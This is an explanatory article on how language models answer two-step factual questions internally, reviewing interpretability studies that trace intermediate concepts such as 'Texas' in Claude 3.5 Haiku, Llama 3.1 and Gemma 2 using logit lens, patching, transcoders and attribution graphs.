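# How Language Models Answer Two-Step Factual Questions Internally: Intermediate Concepts, Direct Routes and Stated Reasoning

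## What does it mean for a model to answer a two-step question without writing the steps?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". That answer follows from two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the network either identified the state internally or produced "Austin" without doing so.

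It helps to treat a relation as a function that takes one entity to another. If r₀ is "the state containing" and r₁ is "the capital of", then r₀(Dallas) = Texas and r₁(Texas) = Austin. In the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, the whole question becomes

e₂ = r₁(r₀(e₀))

where e₀ is Dallas, e₁ = r₀(e₀) is Texas and e₂ is Austin. Each application of a relation is a hop. The unstated entity e₁, which links the two hops, is the bridge entity.

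Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They distinguish this from the easier case in which the prompt states both facts. Here the model has to draw both facts from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Doing so without writing any intermediate step is called latent reasoning. A model that first writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" is using a chain of thought instead.

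The formula describes the question, not necessarily how the model computes the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a network might break the question into single hops, or it might have learned r₁ and r₀ as a single relation that maps a city directly to its state capital.

### One forward pass

The network first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has 48 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position i, layer ℓ adds two things to the vector that it receives:

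x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The running total x is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

The term a comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. Because later positions are excluded, the vector at "Dallas" in the Dallas prompt can take in information from "capital" and "state", which come before it, but the vector at "capital" never receives any from "Dallas".

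The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised example of how an MLP could store a fact, in which one unit responds to "Golden Gate Bridge" and a single large weight from that unit adds "in San Francisco" to the output.

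After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. To continue the text, the model appends a token and runs again.

### Why the number of layers matters

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that in a model with L layers, it can travel at most L steps before the prediction. A longer prompt adds computation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps available.

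Suppose the parameters that store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas sit in layer 10. The model then has to identify Texas by the end of layer 9. If it identifies Texas only in layer 15, it can't use the stored fact in that pass, because layer 10 has already run. Writing the word "Texas" removes the problem, because the word enters the next pass at the first layer and every layer can use it.

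*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest version examined to 11,662 in the largest. An operation is something like adding two numbers, so these figures are not counts of reasoning steps.

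Two hops should fit easily. Mathematical limits on depth do exist, but they start to bind much further out. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved that for some sets of relations a transformer answering k-hop questions needs

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits per number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the starting entity. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768 and H = 12, at 16 bits, the right-hand side is k divided by about 1.2 million. That rules out nothing at k = 2.

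A model does not always need a separate layer for each hop. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains whose links are all in the prompt. They proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of hops is enough, because attention can process many positions in parallel. The proof does not cover facts stored in particular layers, where the second lookup may have to wait for the first.

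It is less clear whether large pretrained models use their later layers for later hops. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that tested multi-hop questions, among other tasks, and found no evidence that they do. That work averaged over all tokens in the generated answers, which could hide an effect at a single position.

### How a model recalls one fact

To answer a two-hop question, a model must recall at least one fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a model recalls a single fact. The researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They then disabled parts of the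 computation and measured what changed.

According to Geva and colleagues, recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early layers add a wide range of related information, a step they call enrichment. When they translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" into words, the top words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. The share averaged 19% for the best of the subject's token vectors in GPT-2 before any layer had acted on them. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

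Meanwhile, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject and carries it there. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking the last position's attention to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, while blocking attention to the subject had its largest effect in later layers, where it lowered that probability by up to 60%.

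The extraction step is selective. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the contribution of at least one attention layer, taken alone. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

The early enrichment, at least, roughly holds for newer models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vector at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models from Meta and Alibaba, to see when further processing at the subject's position stopped mattering. On average, that happened at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

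Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For more than 80% of the facts, they also found a second set of layers, deeper in the network, that could do the same job. They call the common view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

The relative contributions of early MLPs and early attention also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen-based models. MLP enrichment still occurs in Qwen models. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured it in several open models, including Qwen2.5 7B. They also caution that deleting an MLP's whole output removes everything it wrote, so the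 damage cannot all be attributed to losing the associations measured in it. The same caution applies to the 2023 experiments.

Chaining two such recalls is difficult if enrichment happens in early layers and extraction in late ones. By the time the model extracted "Texas" as an attribute of Dallas, it would already have passed the layers that enrich Texas as a subject. But "Texas" is the kind of word that enrichment adds to the Dallas vector, so it may be available long before extraction.

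### Four ways to reach "Austin"

A network could take a chained route, first representing Texas and then using that representation to get to Austin. It could also use a shortcut, which is any way of reaching the right answer without the bridge entity. For example, "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" may have occurred together often enough in the training text, or the network may have learned the fused relation from city to state capital. A direct route is the pathway inside the network that carries out such a shortcut, from the question's words to the answer.

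The two can also occur together. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to combine several pathways, from matching words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found signs of both kinds of processing in one model. When it gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, but the director did not show up at all when it gave the birth year of a film's director.

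In the least impressive case, the model guesses from the relation alone, without using Dallas. The phrase "the capital of the state" already makes American state capitals likely answers, and Austin is a prominent one.

All four print the same word. They come apart when someone interferes with the network's activity, or changes the question:

| Strategy | "Texas" removed from the activity | "Texas" replaced by "California" | "Dallas" changed to "Oakland" in the question |
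|---|---|---|---|
| Chained route only | "Austin" loses its support | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |
| Direct route only | "Austin" | "Austin" | "Sacramento", if a direct route exists for Oakland too |
| Both at once | "Austin" weakens, may survive | "Sacramento" gains, "Austin" keeps some support | "Sacramento" |
| Guess from the relation | "Austin" | "Austin" | "Austin" |

Removing an intermediate concept and replacing it test different things. If the model stops answering "Austin" when an experimenter removes "Texas", the answer depended on something in the removed activity, though an imprecise removal can also disrupt an answer for unrelated reasons. If replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", the result is much less likely to be an accident. It shows that a route from state to capital exists and can control the output, but not how much that route contributed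 before the intervention, particularly if the experimenter injected "California" at unnatural strength.

If the model still answers "Austin" after losing "Texas", that result is ambiguous too. Hochman and colleagues review earlier work on self-repair, in which backup components take over only after the main ones have been disabled. The answer might therefore come from a pathway that was inactive in the normal run.

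### Reading and changing the activity

To remove or replace "Texas", a researcher has to find it first. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It takes the vector h at some layer and position and applies the network's own final conversion:

p = softmax(W·h)

Here W is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores, and p gives a probability for every token. In practice, the network's usual rescaling is applied to h first. Yang and colleagues used these probabilities to score how strongly a model recalls a bridge entity. They took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated the log probability it gave to the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

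The logit lens is a crude tool. It shows only what aligns with the output vocabulary, one token at a time, and different layers may represent the same feature differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced an alternative, *Patchscopes*, which has the model put its own vectors into words. The researcher runs the original prompt, takes a vector from that run, and inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt written to draw out the vector's content. The model then completes this prompt. The method was applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great" and yielded first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

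The layers after the insertion process the vector further, so they can add information it did not contain. For example, if the inserted vector encodes only "Dallas", the model may well describe a city in Texas because it retrieved the state during the second run.

Patching in the ordinary sense keeps to the original question and measures an effect on the answer. Yao and colleagues describe it as three runs. The clean run processes the question normally. The corrupted run processes a different question. The patched run repeats the clean one, except that at a chosen layer and position it uses the corrupted run's vector. The effect is the fall in the probability of the right answer:

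effect = P(clean) − P(patched)

The meaning of the number depends on which second question is used. Yao and colleagues worked with four-hop questions, and for each test they picked a second question whose entities differed from the first question's at only one hop, so a drop points to the entity at that hop.

Ablation removes or suppresses activity, for instance by setting a component's output to zero or by blocking attention between two positions. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, because blocking only one layer can appear to have little effect if the information has already moved between the positions in an earlier layer.

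The logit lens and Patchscopes show what someone can decode from a vector, but much of that information may go unused. Only an intervention on the original run tests whether the network uses it. The vector for "Iron Man" yielded "Ultron" and "armor" with no question about either. A vector for "Dallas" could likewise yield "Texas" in a prompt about the city's mayor, where the state is irrelevant. Kukreja and colleagues observed this kind of enrichment when they put irrelevant sentences such as "Computers are useful" in front of factual prompts. The MLPs added associated words at the irrelevant tokens too. A readable "Texas" in the middle of the Dallas prompt is therefore expected if the model uses a chained route, but ordinary enrichment would also produce it if the answer came by a direct route.

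The opposite inference also fails. Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the subject's full name across the layers their models needed to recall a fact. They recovered it in 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, although the models had answered all of those prompts correctly.

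## What happens inside a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question. Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin", giving that answer a probability of 98%. The researchers found a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as connections that led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

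The researchers built a more readable substitute for Haiku and traced how it arrived at "Austin". They then interfered with activity inside Haiku itself to test whether the same explanation held there. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the substitute matches Haiku and whether the tests could have shown that explanation to be wrong.

### A substitute made of readable parts

The units inside an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A researcher is therefore unlikely to find one neuron that could be labeled "Texas".

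Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. The transcoder has far more units, called features, than the MLPs have neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many stand for something a person can recognise. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

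Each feature belongs to a layer and reads the residual stream there. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activities of that layer's features are

f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) is a matrix learned in training. The JumpReLU function sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. An active feature can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that point send there:

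m̂(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · f(1) + D(2→ℓ) · f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · f(ℓ)

The matrices D are also learned and determine what each feature adds at each later layer. Training minimises the squared difference between m̂ and the real MLP output m, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features.

The imitation is far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen's team also replaced the MLPs entirely with a transcoder in a smaller, 18-layer research model. The modified model produced the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were chosen because the original completed them correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

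To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation at every token and layer. These additions are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret what they contain. The researchers also copy the attention weights that Haiku computed for the prompt, called attention patterns, and the factors it used to rescale its vectors, and hold both fixed. This patched version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

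The exact match is not evidence that the features are good. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so a transcoder full of useless features would match too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a harder standard, under which a good replacement should explain the behaviour on its own, and interfering with it should have the same effect as interfering with the original.

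### From features to a graph

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph for the prompt, with features, input tokens, error nodes and candidate answers as its nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge(s→t) = f(s) · w(s→t)

Here f(s) is the activity of the source s, and w is the combined weight of all paths from s's output to t's input. Some paths stay at one token position in the residual stream, while others pass through attention heads to a later position. The total input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges, so a researcher can calculate how much of the input to an "Austin" feature came from Texas features and how much from Dallas features.

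Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of the edges coming into each node, scale them to sum to one, and put them in a matrix A. Since A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

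People label a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active and the words it makes more likely, then group features with similar roles. In the Dallas graph, no single feature simply meant "Texas". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes several features for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. The researchers grouped these features because none was specific to a particular city. The "capital" group contains four features that respond to the English word and others that respond to the idea, including one that is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province.

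The researchers could have made some of these decisions differently. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but they put it there because its main effect in this prompt is to promote the token "Austin". They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which limits how far they could have fitted the groups to the results. Grouping also seems hard to avoid. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

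### The Dallas graph

The graph has two branches that meet near the answer. In one, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". In the other, the "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" features.

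Both branches support "Austin", but neither would be enough alone. Texas features could just as well support "Houston", and a general push towards capitals could support "Albany".

A model recalls a single fact in much the same way. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while another ran from the athlete's name to features about basketball. The Dallas graph is similar but has an extra step at the start, from Dallas to Texas. Texas, which the prompt never mentions, then has the same role as Michael Jordan in the simpler question.

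The model still has to identify Texas early enough to use it. Lindsey's team describe a pattern in many of their graphs in which earlier positions in the prompt tend to matter only in the early layers. Much of the remaining computation then happens at the last position, after information from the earlier positions has been copied there. This pattern would help because, if "Texas" reaches the last position early, the later layers there are left for finding the capital.

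Positive edges also run directly from the "Dallas" features to the "say Austin" features, alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and compare it to the coherent feedforward loop in biological networks, in which one element promotes another both directly and through an intermediate. They found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they investigated.

### Suppressing one group at a time

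Everything so far describes the substitute. To find out whether Haiku works the same way, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, multiplying the group's normal activity by minus two. They recorded how the other groups and the answer changed.

Suppressing "Dallas" made the "Texas" and "say Austin" features less active but hardly changed "say a capital". Haiku's most likely answers were then the capitals of other states, with 34% for Albany and 33% for Sacramento. Suppressing "capital" made "say a capital" and "say Austin" less active and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to continue with words that were not capitals. One would expect these results if two separate branches meet late.

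The intervention method guarantees some of this agreement. The researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once, at the start, and hold them fixed, so the model responds freely only after the last layer in that range. Within the range, with attention also fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the same linear effect that the graph already lists as an edge. A drop in "Texas" after "Dallas" is suppressed may therefore show little more than the edge weight already did.

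The later consequences are a real test because "say Austin" might have stayed active through some mechanism missing from the graph, or the answer might not have changed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in Haiku's output as the most important evidence. The Dallas test succeeded by that standard, since Haiku switched from the right capital to the capitals of the wrong states.

This test doesn't separate the chained route from the direct one, though, because both begin at "Dallas". It also doesn't show what Haiku would answer without information about the city. Setting the Dallas features to a negative value not only removes them but also suppresses everything they normally support, including Texas and Austin. If the relation alone made "Austin" a likely answer, the test would have hidden that.

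There are also two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, which stops attention heads from compensating for the intervention. A later paper from the same group suggests that this compensation can be substantial. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku repeats a name from earlier in a text. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Haiku might therefore be harder to push away from "Austin" than the Dallas experiments suggest when its attention patterns are free to change.

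### Replacing Texas

The replacement experiments are more informative. The researchers ran the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", which produced a graph of the same form, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%.

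The researchers repeated this with four other places, each taken from a similar prompt about a different city. In every case, they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity.

| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength of injection | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
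| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps produced the right capital each time, which indicates that the Texas features help find the answer and are not just by-products of reading "Dallas". The answers are also too specific to come from word association alone, since features for California could have made "California" or "Los Angeles" more likely. Haiku gave the capital, so it combined the injected place with the request for a capital that was still active from the original prompt. The network evidently has a second hop that finds the capital of a represented place, and that hop can control the answer.

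The three places that are not US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey's team suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism the Dallas prompt activates. The prompt asks for a state, and the "state" features remained active throughout. Resistance from the direct Dallas-to-Austin connections cannot explain the difference, because those connections were present in all five tests and 2× strength was enough for California and Georgia.

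Strong injections are weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because a feature at many times its usual activity may have effects that it never has in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of strengths is somewhat ad hoc. To change an answer, they often have to set features well below zero or inject them at levels far above their usual range. They suspect, plausibly, that this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism, so altering them leaves the rest intact. The Constantinople result shows that the second hop can work even for the Byzantine Empire, but it is weak evidence of how Haiku finds the capital of Texas. The California result, at 2×, is much closer to normal operation.

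### How strong is the direct route?

None of these experiments can show how much the direct connections from Dallas matter. "Austin" had at most 3% left after the swap to California, but the negative setting makes it unsafe to conclude from this that those connections hardly matter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 6 units of input from Texas, 3 directly from Dallas and 2 from "say a capital", and that it needs 4 to become active. If a researcher sets Texas to zero, 5 units remain and the feature stays on. If the researcher instead sets Texas to minus two times its value, its contribution becomes −12, the total falls to −7, and the feature switches off. The direct connection from Dallas is half as strong as the one from Texas and, together with "say a capital", is enough to keep the feature active, yet the second experiment makes it look irrelevant.

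The published tests suppress or replace whole groups, so they show that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but they don't measure what the direct route adds. A cleaner test would cut only the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, or only the connection through Texas.

There is also some doubt whether Haiku itself contains the direct connections in the form the graph shows. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small artificial network that computes logical functions and whose true steps the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder could rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps, reproducing the right behaviour without showing how the network arrived at it.

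Even if Haiku always goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, the graph could contain an edge from Dallas to Austin that corresponds to no separate route in Haiku. A Dallas feature in an early layer of the transcoder can write to every later MLP output, so after training it might supply part of the late "Austin" signal itself. The penalty on active features favors this shortcut, which imitates the MLPs just as well with fewer of them.

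Ameisen and colleagues observed something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A more conventional transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The conventional version also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Merging repeated steps makes a graph far easier to read, which is one reason to use the method, but it changes the order of causes in the graph.

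This bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it casts more doubt on the direct connections than on the Texas step. The Texas step appeared in the graph despite the bias, and the replacement experiments support it independently. It remains uncertain how large the bias is in practice. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and consists of cases where the two kinds of transcoder lead to sharply different explanations for the same behaviour.

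Even if the edge is real, "direct" only means that no other feature lies between its two ends. "Dallas" comes one position before the end of the prompt, so its influence on the answer has to travel through attention heads, which can transform the information they carry. The original graphs do not show these transformations. When Haiku gave the French for the opposite of "petit", for instance, its graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not show how one led to the other. Kamath and colleagues later found that a limited set of heads was responsible for this step, and that these heads were active partly because of features for the idea of an opposite.

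Something similar could underlie the Dallas-to-Austin edge. The early layers may well add "Austin" to the "Dallas" vector, and attention heads could then extract it as they would the answer to a one-hop question. This is a guess, because Kamath and colleagues did not apply their newer method to the Dallas prompt.

### How far one prompt can be generalised

Lindsey and colleagues make claims only about the examples they present. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from among these successes. This success rate can't be used to estimate how often Haiku uses a chained route, because the researchers mostly could not tell what the model was doing on the other three quarters of the prompts.

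There is also some evidence that this method doesn't just find whatever steps its users expect. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to confirm that a banana is yellow. They expected it to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear sign of this. Certain attention heads responded directly to whether "yellow" and "banana" fit together, and others responded when the colour was wrong. Since the method can fail to show an intermediate step that a person would have thought obvious, the appearance of Texas is somewhat more convincing.

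More systematic checks had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, removed each feature in turn from the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph had put the effects in the right order. They also disturbed the 18-layer model and its substitute in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Paths with fewer intermediate concepts are therefore more trustworthy, and the Dallas question, with only one, is about as simple as a multi-hop question can be.

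The Dallas question also involves very familiar places. This matters because the transcoder often lacks features for obscure people and places, and unreadable error nodes then dominate the graph. Yet a model is least likely to have learned a direct route for obscure combinations of facts, since its training text will seldom have mentioned the first entity together with the answer. Dallas and Austin must occur together in an enormous number of documents. The method therefore works best on questions where a model has had the most opportunity to learn a direct route, and reveals the least about those where the model would have to combine the facts. Later researchers have used other tools and models. *ADAG* (2026), for example, traces the same Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

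## Do other models and other tools show the same intermediate step?

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the tool that revealed its Texas step reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. Researchers have since looked for the same step in open models from Meta and Google and in newer Claude models, using tools with different weaknesses. An intermediate concept appears in nearly all of these studies, but how much the answer depends on it varies greatly between questions.

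### Neurons instead of learned features

One way to check the transcoder is to trace the Dallas question without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so this method needs no substitute for them and leaves no error nodes.

Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because individual neurons are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the wrong point, in the MLP's final output, after its second matrix has mixed them together. Arora's team used the values just before this mixing.

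They tested this choice on grammar, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They kept a small set of neurons C working normally, fixed all the others at their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in score between the right and wrong verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. About 200 neurons were enough to bring this ratio close to 1. The team needed roughly a hundred times as many units when they used the MLP outputs instead.

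They then wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To score a neuron, they multiplied its activity by its estimated effect on the model's five most likely answers, holding attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt. For the Dallas question, this method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: two neurons for Dallas, two for Texas, six each for "capital" and "state", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

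The match is less striking than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and the diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

The interventions are better evidence. Arora's team multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way expected from their labels, while scaling "state" left it unchanged. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states.

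A single neuron in layer 23 had an even clearer effect. According to its automatically generated description, it responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its activity between zero and twice the normal level, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

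So the state is available near the end of the computation, and the model could output it if the push towards naming a capital changed. This doesn't prove that the model derived "Austin" from "Texas", because ordinary enrichment could have supplied "Texas" anyway. The study doesn't include the more telling experiment of replacing Texas with another state.

### What happens when software does the sorting

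*ADAG*, by the same four researchers, removes the human judgement. It gives each neuron two profiles. One records which words in the prompt the neuron's activity comes from, and the other records which candidate answers the neuron makes more or less likely. An algorithm then sorts those from all 50 questions into 64 groups of neurons with similar profiles, and language models label the groups.

The researchers set one group at a time to zero. This is milder than the Haiku experiments, which pushed features to minus two times their normal activity. The results for three of the questions were:

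| State in the question | Group set to zero | Llama's most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | None | Austin 96.5% |
| Texas | "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Texas | "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| California | "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| California | "capital city first token" | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
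| Georgia | "Georgia Savannah" | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
| Georgia | "capital city first token" | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |

In all three cases, the model names the state without the push towards a capital. The groups for places have less consistent effects. Removing "Dallas Texas" nearly halves the probability of "Austin", while removing "Los Angeles California" hardly affects the probability of "Sacramento".

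The labels show that these groups also combine the city with its state, probably because of the method. Texas neurons and Dallas neurons have similar profiles, since both get much of their activity from the word "Dallas" and make "Austin" more likely. The automated version therefore recovers the general structure of the circuit but doesn't clearly separate the city from the bridge entity. The 52.7% left for "Austin" can't be attributed to a direct route from Dallas, because the intervention suppressed the city's neurons along with the state's.

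The Georgia question has a different problem. Setting supposedly irrelevant groups to zero, such as one for Massachusetts abbreviations, left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%. Llama therefore seems to have been more likely to give the wrong answer even without any intervention, often identifying the state but not going on to name its capital.

### How often the bridge entity appears

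Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, counted how often the bridge entity appears. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100 questions. The bridge entity was a US state in half of them and a country other than the US in the other half. They used conventional transcoders, which avoid the problem that cross-layer transcoders tend to merge successive steps.

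For each question, the researchers cut the attribution graph down to about 40–80 features. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each feature based on the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then sorted the descriptions into named groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one group corresponded to the right state or country. The researchers checked the other three by hand. Two contained features for the bridge entity that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none.

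GPT-5 mini had some help in finding the intermediate step. It was given the question and Gemma's most likely answers, it was instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, and it could presumably identify Birmingham's state on its own. But its instructions also required group names to come from the feature descriptions, so it should not have been able to add a state that none of those descriptions mentioned.

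The researchers also didn't run the same count on control questions where the state is irrelevant, such as who the mayor of Dallas is. The pruned graphs contain only features with a sizeable estimated influence on the answer, so the bridge features are less likely to be a mere by-product, but this remains possible. Setting the bridge features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. Both effects also appeared on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong.

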